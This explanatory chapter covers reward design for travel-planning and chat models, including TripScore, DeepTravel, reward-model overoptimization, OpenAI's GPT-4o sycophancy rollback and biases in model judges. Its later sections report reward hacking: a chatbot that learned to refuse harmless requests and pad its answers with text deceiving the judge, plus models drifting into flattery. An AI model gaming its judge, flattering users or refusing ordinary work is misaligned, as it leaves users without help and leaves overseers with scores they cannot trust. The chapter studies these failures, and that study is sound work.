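Programs can often solve the constraints that they can check. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model only to translate the request into code. The code passes the constraints to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and numerical conditions or proves that none exist.

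For example, a five-day trip to two cities needs three journeys. If the days are numbered from 0 and the journeys take place on days t₀, t₁ and t₂, the conditions are t₀ = 0, t₂ = 4 and t₀ < t₁ < t₂. The second journey can therefore be on day 1, 2 or 3. Further conditions link these days to flights, hotels, restaurants and prices, and the solver searches for a combination that satisfies all the conditions.

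This system produced passing plans for 93.9% of TravelPlanner's test requests with Claude 3 Opus as the translator, and for 90.2% with GPT-4. An extra step that first put the request into a fixed format raised GPT-4's result to 97.0%. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote the plans itself, only 4.4% passed, even with all the information supplied. This suggests that most of the difficulty lay in keeping track of many constraints at once rather than in understanding the request. Simple search isn't enough, however, since a program that just picked the cheapest options produced no passing plans.

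Hao and colleagues gave the solver system formal translations of three example requests, covering nearly every type of constraint, while Planner-R1 had to discover the unstated rules by trial and error. But somebody had to write those rules into Planner-R1's reward too. Writing a complete checker for a trip is already much of the work of describing the problem to a solver. The trained model's advantage is that it can plan without a formal translation of each new request.

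A solver can also take a long time on large problems. Hao and colleagues set a limit of 30 minutes, which 1.3% of the requests exceeded. The solver's guarantee covers only the conditions it receives. If the language model leaves out "no flights", the solver may return a plan that meets every condition it received but includes a flight, much as Lean can accept a correct proof of a mistranslated theorem.

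When no plan is possible, the solver can identify which constraints conflict, and the language model can suggest a change. Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests for Christmas trips, with simulated travellers who refused to give up certain wishes, such as their budget or a non-stop flight. Within 20 rounds of suggestions, the system found a workable trip in 81.6% of cases on average. Such conversations help travellers choose between wishes they have already stated. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) criticises earlier travel benchmarks for paying too little attention to unstated preferences, which a model would have to draw out of travellers.

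### When two plans both pass

Suppose two plans for three days in Chicago meet every constraint. One fills each day with whichever attractions come first in the database. The other builds each day around a neighbourhood, leaves a free afternoon after the late flight and saves the best restaurant for the last night. Both earn 5 under Planner-R1's dense reward and 1 under its full-pass reward, because none of TravelPlanner's constraints covers the pace of a day or whether the attractions would interest the traveller. A plan that costs half the budget gets no extra credit either.

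Bui and colleagues' description of the problem allows for such differences. It uses hard constraints to rule out plans and a separate numerical score for preferences to rank the rest. But TravelPlanner's pass rate measures only whether plans meet the hard constraints, and the quality of a preference score is limited by the information used to compute it.

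## Itineraries when the traveller says little

Most people who ask a travel company for an itinerary give a city and a number of days, or a sentence about what they have in mind, rather than a budget, a room type and a cuisine. A program can still check the plan for closed museums and impossible connections, but the request omits much of what would make the trip good for them. Two Chinese companies, the travel agency Trip.com and the ride-hailing firm DiDi, have trained and deployed models to handle such requests. Trip.com based its reward on rules, while DiDi used a model judge.

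### Why passing the checks isn't enough

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TripTailor*, compared models' plans with itineraries published by travel companies. They collected nearly 4,000 highly rated itineraries from Chinese online agencies and had a language model write a request for each one. Other models then planned a trip for each request. A program checked the plans against seven rules, such as staying within the budget and not repeating a restaurant, and two automatic judges compared each plan with the original itinerary.

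The system that followed the rules most often took a small model, GPT-4o mini, through a fixed series of planning steps. It followed all seven rules on 63.3% of the requests, but only 16.2% of its plans both followed the rules and beat the original according to at least one judge. GPT-4o followed all the rules more often than DeepSeek-V3 (21.5% versus 14.4%), but the two scored about the same on the stricter measure (7.5% and 7.8%).

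The comparison favours the original itineraries, because the requests were written to fit them. The judges were also often wrong. In a check against 100 plans that people had ranked by hand, about four in ten of their combined verdicts in a plan's favour were mistaken (a precision of 61%). The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, the weak link between following the rules and beating a real itinerary is what one would expect if the rules leave out much of what makes a trip good.

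Some of what the travellers left out was easy to measure, such as the distance between stops. Consecutive stops were about 17 kilometres apart in the models' plans and 7.3 kilometres apart in the originals. Shen and colleagues reported these distances separately because no single route is correct. A reward can still give more credit for shorter routes.

### What travellers ask for

*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 300,000 requests that people made in one month through Trip.com's planning tool. In 39.3% of them, the traveller gave only a destination and a trip length. Another 38.3% were in the traveller's own words, and 22.4% used the tool's list of preferences. TravelPlanner and most other benchmarks assume that travellers state detailed constraints, so they mainly test the least common kind of request.

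Qu and colleagues built two sets of requests from these logs. The larger contains 4,593 minimal requests, reduced to a destination and a trip length. To test whether a model can follow preferences, the researchers then added some that the travellers had not expressed, drawn from a fixed list that covers budget, pace, physical effort and interests. The other set contains 277 free-text requests of more than ten words, including one for a Harry Potter trail and some that fit a trip around a meeting. In both sets, the model receives a list of available transport, hotels and attractions, so it has to plan but not search.

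Solvers do very well when every wish is a formal condition, but they have trouble with free text. One traveller to Beijing had a meeting all day and wanted to rest on Thursday. One system translated this into conditions that required visits to attractions named "Meeting" and "Rest". No such attractions existed, so the solver reported that no plan was possible. Only about 2% of the system's plans for free-text requests passed even the format checks.

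### How TripScore scores a plan

TripScore gives each plan a single number, so it can compare any two plans for the same request. It starts with a feasibility gate, a set of rules that a program can check. The format rules require a fixed structure, with names and times that match the supplied data. The commonsense rules require, among other things, that sights are open when the traveller visits and that the plan includes a hotel wherever one is needed.

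A plan that breaks a format rule scores −3. A plan with a valid format that breaks a commonsense rule scores 0. If a plan passes the whole gate, its score is

score = 2 + general quality + m × fit with preferences

General quality and fit with preferences both run from 0 to 1, so even the dullest feasible plan beats one that can't work. The multiplier m is 0.10 for minimal requests and 1.40 for free text. General quality is a weighted average of seven items:

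| What the plan should do | Scored by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fill each day with 4 to 10 hours of activities | Rule | 0.70 |
| Group nearby attractions together | Rule | 0.70 |
| Keep the same hotel within a city | Rule | 0.50 |
| Make use of the daytime | Rule | 0.40 |
| Avoid repeating attractions | Rule | 0.20 |
| Include different kinds of attraction | Model | 0.20 |
| Include famous landmarks | Model | 0.10 |

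The weights add up to 2.80. A four-day plan that is perfect except for one day with 11 hours of activities scores 0.75 on the first item, because three of its four days are within the limits. This lowers its overall score by 0.25 × 0.70 ÷ 2.80, or about 0.06. A plan that is perfect except that it leaves out every famous sight loses 0.10 ÷ 2.80, or about 0.04. One overlong day therefore lowers the score more than missing all the landmarks, which some first-time visitors would find strange.

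For minimal requests, rules also measure how well a plan fits the traveller's preferences. For example, hotel stars are used to check the budget, and a cheap trip should have hotels with at most two. For free-text requests, a model judge rates how well the plan fulfils the request, out of 5. Each point changes the total by 0.2 × 1.40 = 0.28, more than four times the penalty for the overlong day, so the judge's rating matters far more than any single rule.

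### Experts who disagree about the same trip

Qu and colleagues based the weights on the choices of 203 professional travel planners. The experts compared 1,468 pairs of plans for destinations they knew well, and all the plans had passed the gate. Three experts saw each pair, and each chose one plan, the other or neither. The researchers then tried many combinations of weights and kept the one whose scores agreed most often with the majority.

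On average, two experts agreed on 71.69% of the pairs, and all three agreed on 59.00%. These figures imply that two experts outvoted the third on about 38% of the pairs, and that all three gave different answers on the remaining 3%.

TripScore matched the majority's choice 60.29% of the time. Guessing would have matched it about half the time, because the comparison left out pairs without a clear winner. Model judges that compared the plans directly did no better, so the difficulty evidently isn't specific to one formula. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 60.09%, and TripScore reached 61.22% when it used the same model for the items that rules can't score.

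This is a weak training signal. If the majority is right, the score orders about 60% of pairs correctly and about 40% incorrectly. Even if the errors were random, that 20-point difference would make the signal only about a fifth as strong as a perfect ranking. The errors are unlikely to be random, because the formula always gives higher scores to the same things, such as compact routes. The gate is much more reliable, so this kind of reward is better at teaching a model to avoid impossible plans than to choose between possible ones.

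Always siding with the majority would still contradict about 13% of the individual experts' verdicts on pairs with a majority. How much this matters depends on why the experts disagreed. If some of them were careless or overlooked a problem, taking the majority view removes errors. But if one expert prefers a slow trip and another a busy one, both may be right about different travellers. Training on the majority view then teaches the model to give everyone the more popular kind of trip.

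Qu and colleagues treat the disagreement as error. They assume that each pair has a true answer, which an expert finds about 84% of the time. After correcting for the experts' errors, they estimate that TripScore finds the true answer 68.9% of the time, or 82.1% as often as a typical expert. This estimate is probably too high, because the correction is designed for agreement with a single expert, while the 60.29% is agreement with a majority, which should be more reliable. The assumption that each pair has a true answer may also be wrong, since the experts may simply have different tastes.

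More experts would give a better estimate of what most people prefer, but they wouldn't reveal what a particular traveller wants. Any reward based only on the request has the same limit, because two people with opposite tastes can send the same request.

### Training on the rules alone

Trip.com's model is a version of the open model Qwen3-14B. Qu and colleagues first trained it to imitate 2,094 plans by GPT-5.4 that had passed the gate, then trained it with GRPO on minimal requests, with eight attempts at each. The reward included rules about pace, routes and the added preferences. They left out the items scored by a judge model because the model being trained might learn to exploit the judge, and because rules are faster to apply.

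They then asked three experts to compare its plans with GPT-5.4's, and counted only unanimous verdicts on requests where both plans passed the gate. The table shows how often the experts preferred GPT-5.4's plan, where 0.5 means the two did equally well.

| Training of the 14B model | Minimal requests | Free-text requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.701 | 0.785 |
| Imitation | 0.549 | 0.614 |
| Imitation, then its own best plans | 0.504 | 0.561 |
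| Imitation, then GRPO | 0.477 | 0.513 |

The fully trained model did about as well as GPT-5.4 on both kinds of request, but roughly two thirds of the improvement came from imitating GPT-5.4, before GRPO began. Imitation also produced most of the rise in the share of plans that passed the gate. On minimal requests, that share was about 35% for the untrained model, 77% after imitation and 80% after GRPO. On free-text requests, the figures were about 35%, 65% and 71%.

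The experts' verdicts are also less conclusive than they look. They leave out the pairs on which the experts disagreed, which include many of the cases where taste matters most. The final results are so close to 0.5 that either model could have a small advantage. Qu and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference between imitation and GRPO could be luck.

The trained model's clearest advantage over GPT-5.4 is speed. When GPT-5.4 could revise its plans after a program checked them, it scored higher than the trained model, with 2.36 against 1.87 on minimal requests and 3.13 against 2.20 on free text. But it took more than 100 seconds per plan, compared with about 15 for the trained model.

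Trip.com also tested the model on its customers. Users accepted 16.1% of the model's 113,783 plans, compared with 7.35% of the 425,784 plans from the system it replaced. This is better evidence than the experts' verdicts in one respect, because the users were choosing plans for trips they had asked for. But the previous system used a closed model that Qu and colleagues don't name, so the test doesn't show that customers would prefer the trained model to GPT-5.4. It also doesn't show whether users enjoyed the trips. Most of the paper's authors work for Trip.com, and outsiders can't check the company's logs.

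### Where the rules stop working

Qu and colleagues tested how much the model-scored items matter by ranking planning systems with and without them. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On minimal requests, the ranking by rules alone was close to the ranking by the full score, with a tau of 0.85. On free-text requests, tau was −0.07, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

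Dropping just the rating of how well the plan fulfilled the request reduced tau to 0.01, partly because that rating had a large weight. But the weight came from the experts' choices, which suggests that they cared a great deal about whether a plan did what the traveller had asked.

This seems to conflict with the trained model's good results on free text, since its reward contained only rules. Imitation probably explains most of those results, because the model learned from GPT-5.4's plans what good answers look like as a whole. GRPO may then have improved pacing and routes, which matter on almost any trip. A rule can improve one model's plans even if it isn't a good way to rank different models.

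The low tau makes longer training on the rules risky. If dropping two stops from a Harry Potter trail made the route more compact, the rules would reward the change, and nothing in the reward would penalise it. Qu and colleagues went through the training requests only once, so their results don't show what happens when a model is trained much longer on this score.

### Using a model judge as the reward

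*DeepTravel* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that searches for trains, flights, hotels and attractions before it writes an itinerary. The team, from DiDi and a university in Guangzhou, presented the work at the KDD data-mining conference in 2026. DeepSeek-R1 provides the planner's reward by judging each itinerary against human-written rubrics, a method that Trip.com had avoided.

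The judge checks an itinerary in two stages. It first checks the whole trip, including whether the order of events is possible and whether the plan meets the request. It then compares the itinerary with the result of each search to catch invented or altered details. One real user wanted to travel from Suzhou to a conference centre in Wuhan, arrive before three in the afternoon and stay near the river. The first stage would catch a train that arrived too late, and the second would catch a departure time that didn't match the timetable.

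The reward is 1 if the itinerary passes both stages and 0 otherwise. If it fails the first stage, the judge skips the second, which saves computation. Ning and colleagues store any request on which every attempt fails and retry it later, when the model may have improved.

Checking details against the search results seems to have helped most. When trained without this check, an 8B version of the planner passed 5.25% of the hardest requests that had no personal constraints, down from 20.24%. Without the check on the whole trip, it passed 18.24%. These scores came from the same kind of judge used in training, so a model trained without one of its checks was bound to be at some disadvantage. But people also found serious factual errors in fewer than a fifth of the itineraries after RL, compared with up to half before. Much of the judge's value therefore came from questions with definite answers,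 such as whether a train exists.

### What DeepTravel's 82% measures

Ning and colleagues report that the planner achieved 82.58% accuracy over three months in DiDi's app for business customers. That figure comes from people who graded itineraries for real requests, so it can't be compared with Trip.com's 16.1%, which is the share of plans that travellers accepted.

Its exact meaning is also unclear. The markers judged each itinerary on seven criteria, and Ning and colleagues say that it had to satisfy all seven to count as correct. But only 76.62% of itineraries satisfied the criterion on personal requirements:

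| Criterion | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Understands the request | 92.85% |
| Complete | 98.04% |
| Feasible | 87.63% |
| Affordable and bookable | 84.42% |
| Clear | 92.16% |
| Meets personal requirements | 76.62% |
| No invented facts | 84.42% |

If the percentages all cover the same itineraries, at most 76.62% of them satisfied every criterion, and the share could be as low as about 16%. It would be that low if no itinerary failed on more than one criterion, because the failures would then add up to 83.86%. Perhaps the markers applied the personal criterion only to some requests, or used a looser rule for the overall verdict.

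The model judge agreed with people 82% of the time on 200 itineraries. When the team rechecked the disagreements, they found that the people had been right 93% of the time and the judge 89%. These results are encouraging for a judge whose main task is to find definite errors, but they are weaker evidence of how well it judges taste. The planner did worst on the criterion closest to taste. The people who marked that criterion weren't the travellers, so they could only judge preferences that appeared in the request or the user's records.

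### A wish that nobody expressed

Suppose half the people who ask for three days in Lisbon want museums and the other half want beaches. A plan built around one is worth 1 to the travellers who wanted it and 0.2 to the rest, so its average value is 0.6. A plan that mixes the two is worth 0.7 to everyone. A judge who sees only the request can at best reward the average value, so training will favour the mixture. The mixture is a sensible guess, but each traveller would have preferred a plan built around what they wanted.

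If the model first asks whether the traveller prefers museums or beaches, it can give everyone a plan worth 1. Even if the nuisance of answering takes off 0.1, the result is 0.9. But rewarding the model's first reply may discourage it from asking. A reply that asks the question has no itinerary, so a judge looking for a finished plan would give it a low score or none. Training would then make the model guess, even though asking gives a better result.

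*CollabLLM* (2025) uses a simulated user to continue the conversation after each reply, and bases the reply's reward on how the possible continuations turn out. A question can then earn credit for the better answer it leads to. The method applies to document writing, programming and mathematics.

The researchers also tested *CollabLLM*'s assistant with 201 real people, who wrote documents with the help of different assistants. Its users were 17.6% more satisfied than users of conventionally trained assistants, and they spent 10.4% less time. The assistant was trained on simulated conversations, so this is good evidence that practice with simulated users can help real ones. It doesn't show that the same is true of planning holidays, where people may find it harder to say what they want.

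### Travellers played by a model

*UserBench* (2025) tests this skill in travel planning by simulating travellers who reveal their preferences gradually and indirectly. It has about a hundred preferences, such as a direct flight or a king-sized bed, and several ways of hinting at each. A traveller who wants a direct flight might complain about a long wait on a previous journey. The model has to notice the hint, ask about anything still unclear and search for options. Irrelevant results and the cost of searching make the task harder.

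*UserRL* (2025) builds on this work to train models with RL. In its travel environment, TravelGym, each preference comes with right, wrong and irrelevant options, and the model must work out which the traveller would choose. The simulated traveller's hidden preferences are recorded in advance, so a program can check the model's choice, which turns an ambiguous goal into a verifiable task.

Real travellers, unlike simulated ones, don't have a file of preferences to consult. Many discover what they want only when they see the options, and may change their minds when they see the price. A simulated traveller can also answer questions indefinitely, but a person may leave after a few. Unless the reward includes a realistic penalty for each question, a model can learn to ask too many.

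The simulated traveller is also part of the verifier, so a model may learn to exploit its habits. If the traveller always reveals a preference when asked one kind of question, training will reinforce that question whether or not it would help a person. TravelGym and *UserBench* use the same traveller, so a model trained on one and tested on the other would encounter the same habits in both. Shen and colleagues noticed a related problem with their requests, which tended to reflect the preferences of the language model that wrote them. They add that real travellers often start with less detail and refine their plans over several exchanges.

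### Guessing from past behaviour

A travel company may already know something about a customer who says very little. A customer who often books quiet hotels near parks, for example, probably wants another one. In *Behavior2Trip*, Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026) train a model to infer people's wishes from their clicks, saves and bookings. Each of their 11,400 tasks combines a short request with about 40 such actions on average.

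Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GRPO. They gave plans in a valid format credit for following commonsense rules and matching the customer's preferences, and penalised faulty search or memory operations. On the hardest tasks, which involve several kinds of preference and more misleading clicks, the trained 14B model satisfied every rule 5.0% of the time. GPT-4.1, an older model without this training, did so 0.5% of the time.

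A model judge passed far more of the same plans, 74.3% of the trained model's and 28.2% of GPT-4.1's. Cheng and colleagues attribute the higher figures to the judge's tolerance of variations that the rules reject. This is plausible, since one small fault can make a plan fail the rules. But the trained model's plans met only 41.2% of the individual preference rules on these tasks, so the judge may also have overlooked real mismatches. The trained model does better than GPT-4.1 on both measures, but it looks nearly useless on one and fairly good on the other. Only real travellers could settle which is more accurate, and none assessed the plans.

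To compare past behaviour with asking questions, the researchers hid the customer's history from the trained 8B model and let it revise its plan after feedback from a customer simulated by GPT-4.1. With neither history nor feedback, the model almost never satisfied all the rules. To do as well as it had with the history, it needed about two rounds of feedback on easy tasks, three on medium ones and five on hard ones. By this measure, the history saves the customer some effort, though both methods led to a fully correct plan only about one time in twenty.

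Cheng and colleagues based the types of preference on real logs, but the histories were artificial, with Gemini 3 Flash simulating the customers' actions. Misleading actions were limited to clicks, so everything a customer saved or booked matched their preferences. Real bookings are a less reliable guide to preferences, because people book the cheapest room when they are short of money, a hotel near the office when their employer pays, and a resort they dislike because their children want to go. Someone who has booked ten business hotels may want something different for a honeymoon, so a booking history would not remove the need for clarifying questions.

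## Chat answers scored by people's approval or by a model judge

People ask chatbots to explain a letter from the tax office, word an apology or say whether a business idea is any good. A program can check very little of the answer, so developers use another model to score it. They either train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer or ask a general language model to judge the answers. Training on either kind of score can improve a chatbot for a while, but with enough training the chatbot may find answers that score well without being good. In one experiment, even the stronger judge meant to measure true quality gave high marks to answers that ignored the request.

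### Turning choices into a score

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to mark each one consistently out of ten. RLHF therefore starts with pairs. A developer shows people two answers to the same request, records which one they choose, and trains a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

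probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose someone asks whether to lend money to a friend, and the reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and e⁻¹ is about 0.37, so the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 1 ÷ 1.37, or about 0.73. With a difference of 2, it would be about 0.88, and with no difference, 0.5.

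Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. If a person chose B, B's score goes up and A's goes down. Choices to which the model gave a low probability have more effect, so in this example a choice of B changes the scores nearly three times as much as a choice of A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both would not change the probabilities.

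RL then uses the reward model's scores as rewards. Nobody has to read the chatbot's answers at this stage, so the chatbot can learn from far more answers than people could compare.

A single score per answer hides differences in taste, as the travel experts' majority verdicts do. If half the people strongly prefer a frank reply about the loan and the other half strongly prefer a gentle one, the two replies get equal scores, as they would if nobody had a preference.

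### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only estimates what people want, and RL searches for answers the model rates highly, including those it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models with between three million and three billion parameters.

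Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against each small reward model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They found the pattern with RL and also with a simpler method, best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

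gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would typically write. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gain disappears. The peak is at d = α ÷ 2β. If α were 0.5 and β were 0.1, the gold score would peak at 0.625 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. By d = 5, the gain would be gone. The formula for RL replaces the second d with the logarithm of d.

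Random errors alone would probably not cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues showed that if the small model's score were the true score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the small model's. A fall suggests that the errors depend on the answers, and that optimisation selects the kinds of answer the small model overrates most.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the peak, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

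Later research has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a study that found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It also cites work in which combining several reward models reduced the damage.

Their own contribution concerns the number of comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to

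√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows and M is the number of comparisons. A developer who lets the chatbot move much further than log M gains nothing and risks a fall in quality. More data helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to four billion. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57% for a straight-line increase with the number of comparisons. Log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the diminishing returns are clear. The researchers selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, without any RL, so the experiments may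 miss failures that appear only when training changes the model.

### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

Both of these experiments used a model in place of people. In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update reached them on 24 and 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on the 28th.

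OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, when the company trains such updates with RL, it scores each response using several reward signals, such as whether the response is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

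Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It still considers the thumbs data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but says user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A signal that is right most of the time can still change which answer training reinforces. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 30% of the reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.67 to 0.62. At 50%, the flattering one scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights, but they show how a moderate change in weights can reverse the result.

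Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. The company's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A person may like an answer at first and regret following it a month later, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records only the first reaction.

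OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before a launch specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

The trial was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training makes a model better at winning approval, the model will probably do well in a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good. The expert testers were a more independent check.

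OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. Its explanation of the cause was an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

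### Asking a model what a good answer is

A developer could instead ask a capable language model to judge the answers. Unlike a user pressing a button, the judge can follow written instructions, such as to ignore flattery and check the facts.

The simplest judge reads one answer and scores it, for example from 0 to 9. Whole-number scores often tie, so *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. If the judge gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the reward is 7.4.

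A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. An answer's reward is then the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group, and a group of eight answers already contains 28 pairs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with single scores.

With either method, the judge can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first, which tends to help. When Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B compare pairs of answers, it agreed with a much larger model 79.8% of the time without reasoning and 85.0% with it.

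Model judges can favor flattery too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate a single feature, such as length, jargon or agreement with the user, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs. They chose the more flattering version about half the time, while three model judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Without further instructions, such a judge would probably have pushed ChatGPT in the same direction as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did.

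Reward models trained on human choices matched people more closely on flattery, but they differed from the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Over all five features, they differed from the majority 39.4% of the time. The training data may partly explain this. When only one of two answers used a list or similar formatting, labellers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from such data to favour lists even where they don't help.

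### Training chatbots against a judge

A judge that agrees well with people on a fixed set of answers may still fail when a chatbot trains on its scores, because the chatbot will write answers unlike any in the set. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested this with a design similar to Gao and colleagues'. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning. It scored answers from 0 to 9 across a wide range of requests, producing about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges based on Qwen3 models.

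Some of the small judges learned only to predict the gold judge's score. Others learned to imitate its written reasoning as well, and then went through a round of RL with the reward

1 − (judge's score − gold score)² ÷ 81

A judge that was three points off earned 1 − 9 ÷ 81, or about 0.89. This round mainly taught the judges to finish their verdicts in the right format. On new answers, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold judge almost equally well.

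The judges then provided the rewards for training three chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. Liu and colleagues used the gold judge to score the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new requests at different stages of training.

Chatbots trained with judges that didn't reason showed the pattern Gao and colleagues had found. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the fall, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the original model.

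With the 4B and 8B judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, its scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, so judged by these scores alone, reasoning had solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues checked 100 answers from the Llama chatbot trained with the 4B judge. They found that it had learned to consistently refuse ordinary, harmless requests and fill the rest of its answer with text that misled the judge about whether refusing was right. The gold judge gave such answers high marks because it was deceived, even though a person who had asked for help with an essay would have got nothing useful.

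The gold judge's instructions already included warnings about this kind of manipulation, because it had appeared in early experiments. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to target the exact trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The Llama chatbot scored 89.6% there, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but it scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard requests. Another Llama chatbot, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard requests, almost level with o3, again by manipulating the judge. The two Qwen chatbots trained with single scores didn't do as well on the benchmark, so the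 trick doesn't emerge as strongly in every model.

Further tests varied how the small judges were trained. The table shows their agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the chatbots at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 89.7 | Low |
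| 8B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge, then RL | 89.3 | High |

The rubric judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the previous judge did, but the chatbots trained with it still performed poorly by the end of training. Agreement on ordinary answers is evidently a poor predictor of how reliably a judge will score a chatbot that is learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

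Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to produce chatbots that the gold judge rates highly. But those ratings were wrong, and a judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn its weaknesses, so that the same tricks work on both. The judges in the first three rows had different weaknesses, and the gold judge could detect when a chatbot was exploiting them. The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, but it fits the results in the table.

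The finding also makes studies that use a gold model less reassuring. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues defined quality as the gold model's score, so they couldn't have detected answers that fooled the gold model too. Liu and colleagues found the problem only because they looked at what the chatbot had written.

### Length, order and a judge's own style

Judges also have milder biases, some of which matter more in training than others. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured several by giving five judges pairs of answers that deserved a tie. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the version with the feature being tested, and −1 means it always chose the other.

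| Judge | Formatted rather than plain text | Longer rather than shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The formatted answers used markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. On length, all five judges usually recognised when a shorter answer was incomplete, but three also favoured answers with needless padding.

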